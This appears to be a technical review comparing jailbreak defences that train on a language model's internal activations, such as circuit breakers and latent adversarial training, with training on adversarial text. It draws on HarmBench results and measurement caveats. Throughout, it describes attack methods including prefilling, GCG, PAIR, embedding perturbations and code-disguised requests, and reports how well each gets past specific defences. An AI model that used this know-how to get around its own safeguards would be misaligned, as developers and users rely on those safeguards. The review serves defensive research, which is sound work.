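# Does Training on a Model's Internals Give More Jailbreak Robustness than Adversarial Data?

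## What deeper access means and how robustness is measured

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Some defences against jailbreaks read or change the numbers that a model computes internally. Others work only with text: the developer adds examples to the training data or uses a separate model to screen inputs and outputs. Defences that use the model's internals take more engineering, but the researchers who favour them say they resist attacks better, including attacks nobody anticipated. These researchers ran the original experiments in 2024 on open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of 2026. Whether internal access adds enough robustness to justify the extra engineering depends partly on what counts as access and how one measures robustness.

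### Tokens, layers and activations

When a language model processes text, software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers. At each of a series of layers, the model combines each token's vector with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to that vector. After the last layer, it uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The vectors produced at these layers are the model's activations, or representations; *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the two words interchangeably. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model based on the design of Llama, Meta's open model family, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers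 per token at each layer. A 100-token prompt therefore produces about 13 million numbers before the model begins its answer.

A user can choose only a model's input tokens, which are discrete, while its internal activations are continuous. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) points out that some internal states correspond to no real input. This helps a defender, who can train the model against failures for which nobody has yet found a prompt. It also helps an attacker who has the weights (the learned numbers that define the model) and can push the model into states that no typed message would produce.

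Refusal training comes after the main training on large amounts of text. People compare safe and unsafe answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the safe ones more likely. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call the result a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. The training signal comes from the text of the answer and does not directly constrain the computation that produces it. Casper and colleagues argue that capabilities the model rarely uses can therefore remain and resurface when a jailbreak gets past the refusal. The case for training on a model's internals starts from this argument.

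*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer's intent, from prompt injections, a closely related attack in which a third party plants text that makes the system act against its user. Several of the defences it examines address only one of the two.

### What the defender touches

Mazeika and colleagues sort defences into system-level ones, which surround the model, and model-level ones, which alter it. The model-level category includes both training on a few thousand extra refusal examples and methods that rearrange activations. A developer deciding what to build needs a finer division, based on what each defence requires access to.

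| What the defender touches | Typical method | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Adversarial data training: fine-tuning on attack prompts or harmful contexts paired with safe responses | Anyone who can fine-tune the model, even through a hosted service |
| The loss and the internals during training | Representation rerouting; latent adversarial training | Whoever holds the weights and can rewrite the training code |
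| Activations at run time | Activation probe | Whoever runs the model |
| Only the text going in and out | Input-output classifier | Anyone who sits between the user and the model |

Representation-level methods include representation rerouting, latent adversarial training and activation probes. Representation rerouting, the training method behind the "circuit breakers" in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), pushes activations on harmful text away from their original direction. In latent adversarial training, an optimiser perturbs the activations while the model learns to behave safely despite these changes. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads activations without changing them.

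Developers usually combine defences that use different kinds of access. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, describes models that are trained to refuse harmful requests and then placed behind input and output filters. The practical value of a representation-level method depends on how much it adds to these other defences. Experiments that test each defence in isolation, as Nasr and colleagues do, cannot measure this directly.

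One method fits the table badly. Mazeika and colleagues published, along with their test set, a defence named Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). Ordinary adversarial data training uses a fixed set of attack prompts. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 prompts and, throughout training, runs an automated search that sharpens a sample of them against the model as it stands at that moment. The model then learns from the sharpened versions, under a loss with three terms:

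$$L = -\log\big(1 - f(t \mid x)\big) \; - \; \log f(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x) \; + \; L_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $f(t \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to text $t$ after prompt $x$. Minimising the first term makes the harmful answer less likely, and minimising the second makes a fixed refusal more likely. The third term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

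Besides a dataset, R2D2 needs the model's weights, a modified training loop and a search for attacks. The search takes about 20 minutes to produce a single attack on a model of 7 billion parameters, so R2D2 keeps its pool of attacks from step to step instead of starting over. The whole run took 16 hours on eight A100 processors. Yet every term in the loss is a function of the probability of some text. Gradients run through all the layers, but no term specifies where an activation should lie. R2D2 therefore belongs on the text side of the comparison, and it shows that a text-side method can place as many demands on a training pipeline as a representation-level one.

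### What the attacker touches

The attacker's access to a model is separate from whether its training used the model's internals, though papers on "white-box" or "latent" methods make the two easy to confuse. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with chat access sees only the text the model generates. One with access to output probabilities also sees the probability the model assigned to each token, and can tell whether a failed attempt came close. One with the full weights can read every activation and compute exactly how a change in the input would affect it. Embedding-space attacks, which alter the continuous vectors fed to the model, require the full weights. Some commercial interfaces offer access between chat and full weights. Zou and colleagues note that a few providers let customers write the opening of the model's reply, which is more than a chat window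 allows but far less than access to the weights.

A defender can train on a model's internals to protect against attackers who control only its inputs. Casper and colleagues perturb activations during training to make the model robust to unforeseen inputs after release, and they explicitly exclude attackers who can reach the activations. Attackers can also have deeper access than the defender used in training, as when a developer publishes the weights of a model hardened only with text examples. An input-output classifier gives no protection in that case, because anyone who runs the downloaded model can leave the classifier out.

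Zou and colleagues tested their method against an embedding-space attack, which they called "unrealistically strong" and treated as a stand-in for the worst case. That description is fair for a model behind a company's interface, but it is harder to accept for the open Mistral and Llama models in their experiments, because anyone who downloads the weights has the access this attack requires.

The other resource to fix in advance is the attacker's compute. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker plenty, as is normal in computer security, and do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of processors running for a day can break it.

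### Attack success rate and HarmBench

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, for a harmful behaviour $y$, an attack $g$ that produces test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and a model $f$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), y\big)$$

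The function $c$ is a judge, in most studies another language model, that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Averaging over many behaviours gives the percentage that papers report.

The behaviours come from HarmBench, which has 510 in categories from cybercrime to harassment. Of these, 110 involve an image and 400 are text only. The text behaviours include 200 self-contained requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material and 100 requests that come with about a page of context. A validation set of 100 behaviours is for tuning, and the other 410 are for testing only. In the first large run, with 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences, every attack did poorly against at least one model and every model did poorly against at least one attack, so a robustness claim means little unless it specifies the attacks. Within a model family, robustness did not vary with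 size between 7 and 70 billion parameters. This gives some reason to take results on small models seriously, though the finding comes from the models of early 2024.

HarmBench is old for this field, but researchers still use it. Nasr and colleagues ran their jailbreak tests on it in 2025, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents it as a standardised framework, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) took its requests from HarmBench because the benchmark is well established. HarmBench requests are mostly single messages, so a score on it is weak evidence of robustness to jailbreaks spread over a conversation.

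HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote would not run. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore measures willingness to comply, not the harm that would follow. HarmBench also tests only one deterministic answer per input, while a real attacker can ask again.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the number of attempts affects the attack success rate (ASR). If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - p)^K$, which is 98 percent when $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two attacks on one Llama 2 model. The attack with an 89 percent success rate had 392 tries at each request, while the attack with a 31 percent success rate had one. Chouldechova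 and colleagues also gave the smallest Llama 2 chat model plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each. For 83 percent of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success, though the researchers considered some of those requests hardly harmful. An ASR from a single attempt and an ASR from the best of many measure different things, so a gap between two defences means nothing if one paper used the first and the other used the second.

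Judges make mistakes too. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the rate a paper will report on average is

$$\mathrm{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe an example in which two systems each have a true failure rate of 50 percent, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The measured ASR is 60 percent for one system and 46 percent for the other, because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each.

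The accuracy of automated judges matters when evaluating representation-level methods. A model with ordinary refusal training declines in recognisable sentences, but one with circuit breakers tends to break off into incoherent text, which few judges were trained on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they performed close to chance. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result covers false alarms among those answers, not how many jailbreaks the judges missed. The study names circuit breakers as a defence whose output might mislead judges further, but did not test this. Zou and colleagues checked their classifier's verdicts by hand, and Nasr and colleagues did the same with their successful attacks, so their figures are more trustworthy than purely automated ones.

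### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so any robustness figure should be reported with an over-refusal rate, which measures how often the model refuses or breaks off on harmless requests. *XSTest* (2023) measures over-refusal with safe prompts and separates full from partial refusals. GPT-4 at the time fully refused 6.4 percent of the safe prompts and partially refused another 2 percent. *OR-Bench* (2024) expanded the test to 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of 1,000, and added 600 toxic prompts to detect models that comply with everything. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) added multi-turn conversations.

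Over-refusal test sets soon end up in training data. Zou and colleagues trained their circuit breakers on XSTest, as examples of behaviour to preserve, so a good score on it afterwards would have proved little. They measured over-refusal on WildChat instead, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. When they compared rerouting with activation probes, they set the probes' threshold so that both refused about the same share of harmless WildChat requests. Without this matching, a defence can achieve a lower ASR simply by refusing more often.

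### The argument for deeper access

The case that Zou et al. and Casper et al. make for training on internals depends on four premises. The extra work is worthwhile for a developer only if all four are true.

1. Harmful outputs pass through internal states that all attacks share. Jailbreaks may arrive as persuasion, in a rare language or inside an image, but the model still has to compute the harmful answer. Zou and colleagues call the representation behind it "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". The weak spot is the possibility of several internal routes to the same text. If they exist, blocking the one that showed up in training leaves the others open.

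2. Training on those states generalises to unseen attacks better than training on examples does. Casper and colleagues observe that adversarial training generally needs an example of a failure in order to fix it, and that a model may learn the surface features of the examples. R2D2 fits the pattern: it helped less against attacks unlike the one in its training loop. The premise covers new attacks, though, and not new kinds of harm. Zou and colleagues still had to supply examples of the harmful outputs they wanted to block, and protection weakened as the tested harms moved away from those in training.

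3. The advantage survives adaptive attackers, who know the defence, change the attack to suit it and spend real resources on doing so. An attack can be absent from the training data and still be a generic one that its designer never aimed at this defence. Success against such attacks is weak evidence about an opponent who has studied it, and Nasr and colleagues pushed the success rate above 90 percent for most of the 12 defences they attacked, the majority of which had originally reported rates near zero.

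4. Nothing cheaper gives the same protection. Zou and colleagues describe input and output filters as "cumbersome, resource-intensive", and stress that a model with circuit breakers needs no guard model and no extra computation in use. But the cost has partly moved into training, where the developer may have to pay it again for each new model. An activation probe draws on the same internal states without retraining anything. If it stops nearly as many attacks at the same rate of over-refusal, a developer can accept the other three premises and still have no reason to retrain the model.

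## Training on the model's internal representations

Representation rerouting (RR) relies directly on jailbreaks sharing internal states, because it is trained on harmful text rather than on the attacks it is supposed to stop. Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes a weaker assumption, that an optimiser can reproduce any effect a jailbreak has on the activations by changing them directly.

### How rerouting works

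Zou and colleagues started with two sets of text. The harmful set, which they call the circuit breaker set, contains short harmful requests and answers that an uncensored model wrote across a wide range of categories. They removed any example that scored above 0.3 against the HarmBench requests on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before, mostly ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset.

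Llama-3 already refuses many harmful requests, which complicates both sets. An example that opens with a harmful request can put the model into a refusing state, and rerouting that state would damage the refusals the developer wants to keep. Zou and colleagues therefore kept only the answers in many harmful examples and added examples of refusals to the retain set. Without the answer-only examples, the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks rose from 2.5 to 5.8 percent. Without refusals in the retain set, it fell from 2.5 to 0.6 percent, but the model became less capable.

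The original model stays frozen as a reference. The model in training has the same weights plus low-rank adapters, pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. Training changes only the adapters. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 131,000 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Zou and colleagues put adapters in all linear layers from layer 0 to layer 20.

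At each training step, both models read the same text, and the training code compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. Write $r_{\text{orig}}$ for an activation vector in the frozen model and $r_{\text{new}}$ for the corresponding vector in the model with adapters. On harmful text, the loss is

$$L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{r_{\text{orig}} \cdot r_{\text{new}}}{\lVert r_{\text{orig}} \rVert \, \lVert r_{\text{new}} \rVert}\right).$$

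The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the original vector is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3). Their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each has length 5, so the loss is 24/25 = 0.96, which means the vectors still point in almost the same direction. If training turns the new vector to (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the loss is 0. At (−3, −4) the cosine would be −1, but ReLU makes the loss 0 there too, so the loss does not push the vectors past a right angle.

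On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two vectors:

$$L_r = \lVert r_{\text{orig}} - r_{\text{new}} \rVert_2.$$

For harmless text, the same turn from (3, 4) to (4, −3) would cost $\sqrt{1 + 49} \approx 7.07$. The total loss weights the two parts with coefficients that shift over the $T$ steps of training:

$$L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}.$$

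For Llama-3, $\alpha$ is 10 and $T$ is 150. At the first step, $c_s$ is about 9.97 and $c_r$ about 0.03. Halfway through they are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the last step both are 5. Mistral uses an $\alpha$ of 5, which halves $c_s$ and $c_r$ at every step. Training therefore begins by changing the harmful representations, with very little weight on preserving the others, and gives more weight to harmless text as it goes on. The run takes 20 minutes on one A100 GPU.

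This loss doesn't train the model to refuse, so the model usually breaks off into incoherent text instead. Zou and colleagues left it to future work to steer these activations towards a refusal or the end of the answer. The cosine also doesn't depend on a vector's length, so (8, 6) gives the same loss as (4, 3). In practice the rerouted vectors often became much longer, although this doesn't lower the loss.

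One alternative to the cosine loss, taken from a method for making models forget hazardous knowledge, pulls activations towards a fixed random vector. On Llama-3, training with this loss failed to converge. On Mistral, it reduced the average ASR to 2.8 percent, compared with 7.0 for the cosine loss, but the model scored 7.1 instead of 7.5 on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following. The cosine loss was therefore the better compromise on Mistral.

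### Results before and after rerouting

Zou and colleagues tested both models on HarmBench requests under ten conditions, one of which involved no attack. The table shows the ASR for seven of these conditions and the average across all ten.

| Attack | Access needed | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain request | Chat | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
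| PAIR: another model keeps rewriting the request | Chat | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Translation into six languages | Chat | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilling: the attacker writes the start of the answer | Control of the reply's opening | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| GCG: automated search for a string to append | Weights | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Optimised input embeddings | Weights | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
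| Vectors added to the activations | Weights | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten conditions | | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Capability hardly changed. The MT-Bench score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama-3. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 on Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 on Llama-3.

The prefilling result fits the proposed mechanism best. The start of the answer determines whether a model with ordinary refusal training refuses, so an attacker can bypass refusal by writing the start. Rerouting acts on the activations for as long as the harmful text continues. When Zou and colleagues gave the rerouted Llama-3 a prefilled harmful opening, the angle between its activations and the original model's began to widen sharply at layer 10, before the model had generated any text. In Mistral, when a key word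 was spelled differently, the change came only after generation had begun.

Rerouting reduced the success of PAIR less than that of any other attack, by about two thirds on Mistral and 60 percent on Llama-3, compared with average reductions of 87 and 90 percent. PAIR needs no access to the weights, only a second language model that revises the request after each failure. One explanation is that revising the request also changes what the model writes in response. The judge may still count the answer as harmful, even though the model's activations differ from those for the harmful text in training.

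Two further experiments extend the result beyond chat. Zou and colleagues rerouted a model that accepts images, then attacked it by optimising an image's pixels with full access to the model's weights. The model complied with 91.0 percent of harmful requests before rerouting and 14.3 percent after. They also tested Llama-3 as an agent, a model that can call software functions such as sending an email. When forced to begin its reply with a harmful function call, it complied with 82 percent of requests before rerouting and 14 percent after. An optimised image differs greatly from a rewritten prompt, so the image result is some of the best evidence that different attacks produce some of the same internal states. But in both experiments, the harmful training examples included some from the new setting.

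Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations, had the lowest ASR in the paper, averaging 0.8 percent. It complied with 7.9 percent of requests under the embedding attack and produced no harmful answers in the other nine conditions. Its MT-Bench score rose to 8.21. Because Cygnet also uses other methods, these results are weak evidence of what rerouting achieves by itself.

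Comparisons with R2D2 and later re-evaluations under stronger embedding attacks affect how far these numbers can be trusted. The original results also need qualifying because Zou and colleagues chose their training settings by testing on attack cases from HarmBench's validation set. Those attacks influenced the design, although they were absent from the training data.

### How much depends on the harmful set

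Zou and colleagues tested how far protection extends beyond the harms in training. They split the harmful set into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and tested every model on all six. ASR was low when the test category matched the training category. Otherwise, it depended largely on how similar the two categories were. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, protected against the others better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Mistral's protection, by contrast, was "relatively robust" to a change of category.

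The Llama-3 result is hard to reconcile with a single internal state that represents harm in general. It fits better with several regions, each tied to a kind of content, that rerouting has to cover one by one. This also affects how to interpret the headline averages, because most HarmBench requests probably resembled training examples. The uncensored model wrote examples across a wide range of categories, and the filter for overlapping wording removed near-copies of HarmBench requests but would miss rephrased versions.

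Strictly, these results don't contradict the claim that rerouting is independent of the attack, because that claim covers new attacks but not new harms. In practice the two overlap, since an attacker who moves a request into fiction, code or another language also changes the text the model will produce, and with it the activations. The translation results show this effect in Mistral but not in Llama-3. On Mistral, rerouting cut the ASR for Italian requests from 50.7 to 6.6 percent, but for Thai requests only from 31.2 to 12.8 percent. On Llama-3, the rates after rerouting were between 2.9 and 5.0 percent in all six languages.

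I think the evidence supports a narrower claim, that rerouting protects these two models against many ways of eliciting content that resembles the harmful set, including several absent from training.

### Latent adversarial training

Rerouting defines its loss on the activations and has no attacker in the training loop. LAT reverses this arrangement. An optimiser attacks the activations, while the loss depends only on the probability of text. Treat the model as two parts: $f_\theta$, which turns a prompt $x$ into activations at some layer, and $g_\theta$, which turns those activations into an answer. In the version Casper and colleagues used, training solves

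$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big),$$

where $y$ is the desired answer and $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model gives it a low probability. The inner step searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that does the most damage, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired answer anyway.

The bound $\epsilon$ limits the length of the perturbation, since a large enough perturbation would destroy the content of any prompt. The optimiser takes a step that increases the damage, and if the perturbation is then longer than $\epsilon$, the optimiser scales it back to length $\epsilon$. With a bound of 5, a perturbation of (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4).

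In this form the attacker only tries to make the desired answer less likely, and a model can fail to refuse without saying anything harmful. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific goal. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$. The optimiser looks for the perturbation that makes $\tilde{y}$ most likely:

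$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

The model then learns to refuse under that perturbation. This targeted version did about as well as the untargeted one against some attacks and much better against others.

The perturbation is added to the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer adds its output to. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt tokens, because the attack and the training target different responses to the same prompt. After some experimentation, they settled on perturbing four evenly spaced layers, with a separate bound on the perturbation at each. In Llama 2, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32.

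The jailbreak experiments began with refusal training, which makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. They then added attacks on the input embeddings, and then LAT, so LAT was not tested alone. For Llama-3-8B, an automated judge counted the following shares of attacks as successful.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Plain request | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many examples + GCG |
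|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 15.1% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Refusal training | 0.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Refusal training, embedding attacks and LAT | 0.0% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

AutoPrompt, like GCG, is an automated search that uses the model's weights. The last column combines GCG with a prompt full of sample exchanges. Refusal training on text produced much of the gain in robustness, but it raised PAIR's success rate, and only the version with perturbations brought that rate below its starting level. The full method took nine times as much computation as refusal training, but about 700 times less than R2D2. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent.

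For Llama-3, the table doesn't show how much LAT contributed and how much the embedding attacks did. Sheshadri and colleagues separated the two on Llama 2, and adding LAT gave the best average robustness for roughly the same computation. Their absolute rates also need some caution, because they checked answers by hand and estimated that in some cases most of those the judge had counted as successes were false alarms. They also found their own prompts that still jailbroke the Llama-3 model after training.

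Comparing the two tables does not show whether LAT or rerouting works better, because the papers use different requests and judges. Under PAIR, the same unmodified Llama-3 has an ASR of 18.7 percent in Zou and colleagues' experiments and 8.9 percent in this paper's. Under prefilling, the rates are 84.9 and 48.8 percent. These gaps are as large as many of the gains that the papers report.

### Perturbing only the input embeddings

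How deep in the model the perturbation needs to go is an open question. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the embeddings, which are the input to the first layer. The optimiser can move each token's embedding by up to 5 percent of the model's average embedding length for Mistral-7B and Llama 2, and up to 10 percent for the smaller Gemma and Phi-3 models. It takes ten steps, and the model then trains against the perturbed embeddings.

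Researchers work with continuous vectors because finding attacks this way takes less computation than searching over discrete tokens. A token search has to try many combinations, while an embedding has a gradient that the optimiser can follow. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) groups embedding-space training and LAT together as ways to avoid the computation of a token search. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a single one of their training attacks takes about 1/128 of the computation of one in R2D2.

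They propose two losses. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses R2D2's three-part loss in slightly altered form, including the term for harmless conversations. The second loss, CAPO, needs no harmless data. It compares the trained model $f_\theta$, under attack, with the original model $f_{\theta_0}$, which sees the prompt without the attack:

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x + \delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

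The quantity $h$ measures how much training has increased the model's preference for the refusal $y$ over the harmful answer $\hat{y}$. The loss is lowest when $h$ equals $1/(2\beta)$, so training stops strengthening the preference at that point. This keeps the model close to the original and makes it less likely to refuse everything.

On five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, both losses made GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN (an automated method that writes readable jailbreaks) much less effective. In the best cases, no attack succeeded. But the evaluation used only 40 HarmBench requests, and zero successes in 40 random trials would be compatible with a true success rate of about 7 percent.

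An embedding attack can reach vectors that correspond to no token, so it is not obvious that robustness would carry over from embeddings to text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies this transfer in a much simplified attention model that learns a task from examples in its context. The training attack shifts the embeddings of those examples within a fixed radius, and the test attack alters the last few examples. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), the analysis helps explain the transfer and led to an extra loss term that improves training. The same paper describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some attacks made of real tokens to the continuous ones and performs better with a similar amount of compute. This improvement suggests that continuous attacks don't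 cover everything that text attacks can do.

### Many directions instead of one

Targeted LAT has a related gap in coverage. At each step the optimiser finds one perturbation that leads to one prescribed answer, usually plain compliance. Real jailbreaks also produce harmful content as role-play, as code or in other languages. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this narrowness limits the whole family of methods. Its criticism extends to ReFAT, which has no target answer but still shifts activations in a single direction, from the average for harmful prompts towards the average for harmless ones.

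Chen and colleagues train 64 directions at once. Their method adds each direction to the activations at layer 10 and records the average shift this causes at layer 20 over a batch of eight harmful prompts. The 64 average shifts form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the optimiser maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The norm is larger when the shifts are large and when they point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 5 give a nuclear norm of about 7.07 if both are (3, 4), and 10 if one is (3, 4) and the other is (4, −3). Although the objective includes no harmful answer, the share of clearly harmful outputs in one run rose from 17 percent with random directions to about 70 percent within a few steps. Different directions produced role-play, code, other languages and plain compliance.

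The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all the directions and to answer harmless ones as the original model would. Chen and colleagues compared the result with earlier methods under seven attacks. The table gives the average over the attacks of a graded score in which 0 means no harmful help. DAT, a method from early 2026, uses a second language model to generate more varied prompts for LAT but keeps the fixed harmful answer.

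| Model | Original | Targeted LAT | DAT | Target-free LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 5.3 |

The largest differences came from an attack that disguises requests as code. Targeted LAT barely lowered the attack's scores, which were between 19 and 23, compared with 22 to 26 for the original models. With target-free training they were between 6 and 9. Models trained with targeted LAT had learned to resist one way of misbehaving, and much of that resistance did not carry over to another. On Llama-3, target-free training did slightly worse than targeted LAT against one attack, a prompt with a few worked examples.

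Every version of LAT may get some of its robustness from refusing more often. On the borderline but harmless prompts of OR-Bench, targeted LAT raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 10 to 38 percent, and target-free LAT raised it to 20 percent. Extra refusals could explain part of target-free LAT's advantage over the original Llama-3, but they cannot explain its advantage over targeted LAT, which refuses more often.

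Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the diversity of the directions. In a test on Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512, and both beat training with a single targeted direction. The other 448 directions therefore added little, but without a run using 64 similar directions, it is unclear whether the improvement from 1 to 64 came from their diversity or their number. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that all LAT methods are limited because adding a vector explores only straight-line changes around the model's usual activations, while real jailbreaks probably cause more complicated changes.

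### Rerouting, LAT and steering side by side

Chen and colleagues did not test rerouting. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares both training methods with a defence that does not change the model's weights. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer one, with 65,000 or more entries (features), of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers train these networks to make activations easier to interpret. Assogba and colleagues gave the model the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it, and looked for features that changed consistently on the request's own words. Their method shifts those features back while the model runs. For fixed settings, this is equivalent to adding one precomputed vector at one layer.

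On three of the four models tested, LAT reached higher peak safety than steering. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the two were comparable, and steering preserved much more of the model's usefulness. Circuit breakers generally came last because they reduced the fluency of answers almost to zero on every model except Llama.

That last result is poor evidence that rerouting damages harmless answers, because Assogba and colleagues measured fluency on answers to harmful requests, where a rerouted model is supposed to produce broken text. The score still reflects a real drawback, since a user would rather see a clear refusal. The comparison is also uneven because the two training methods used about twice as much data as steering, while steering has adjustable strength and each trained model has a single fixed setting. Rerouting needed 500 training steps on these models instead of the original 150,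 so the published recipe may not transfer unchanged to other models.

In the steering experiment, Assogba and colleagues selected their features using only five jailbreak templates, all of which leave the original request intact. Shifting those features also made attacks that reword the request completely, including PAIR, succeed less often. Quite different jailbreaks therefore change something inside these models in a similar way. But effective protection often required shifting tens or hundreds of features. The change that the attacks share seems to be spread widely across the representation, so an attack that produces only part of that change could still work.

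## Training on adversarial data and what a fair comparison requires

Zou and colleagues argue that adversarial data training protects a model mainly against the attacks it has seen. This is the second premise of the case for rerouting and LAT, and how far it is true depends on the training text. A developer can use a fixed set of attack prompts, teach the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, or keep generating new attacks against the model as it learns.

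Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish two ways adversarial training can fall short. The training prompts may not cover the requests people write, and the search for variations of each prompt may miss the most damaging one. Because these errors are independent, a model can refuse an elaborate, machine-optimised attack and still answer a simple rewording of the same request.

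### A fixed set of attack prompts

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on known attacks paired with refusals. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, using 3,725 attacks from HarmBench. The attacks covered many kinds of harm, but the test covered only helping a user make a bomb. Human judges counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave usable detail well beyond Wikipedia, a much stricter standard than HarmBench's. The three fine-tuned versions differed in the share of their training data that was attacks.

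| Version of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Existing jailbreaks | PAIR | Hand-written requests | Automated search for a string to append |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.36% | 0.38% | 100% | 100% |
| 11% attack data | 0% | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| 15% attack data | 0% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 16% attack data | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues were not surprised by the zeros for PAIR, because its prompts resemble the training set. The other two attacks differ more from the training data, and every version of the model failed against at least one of them. The judges graded only about ten answers per model for the hand-written requests, so the rise from 10 to 60 percent is weak evidence that more attack data made the model worse.

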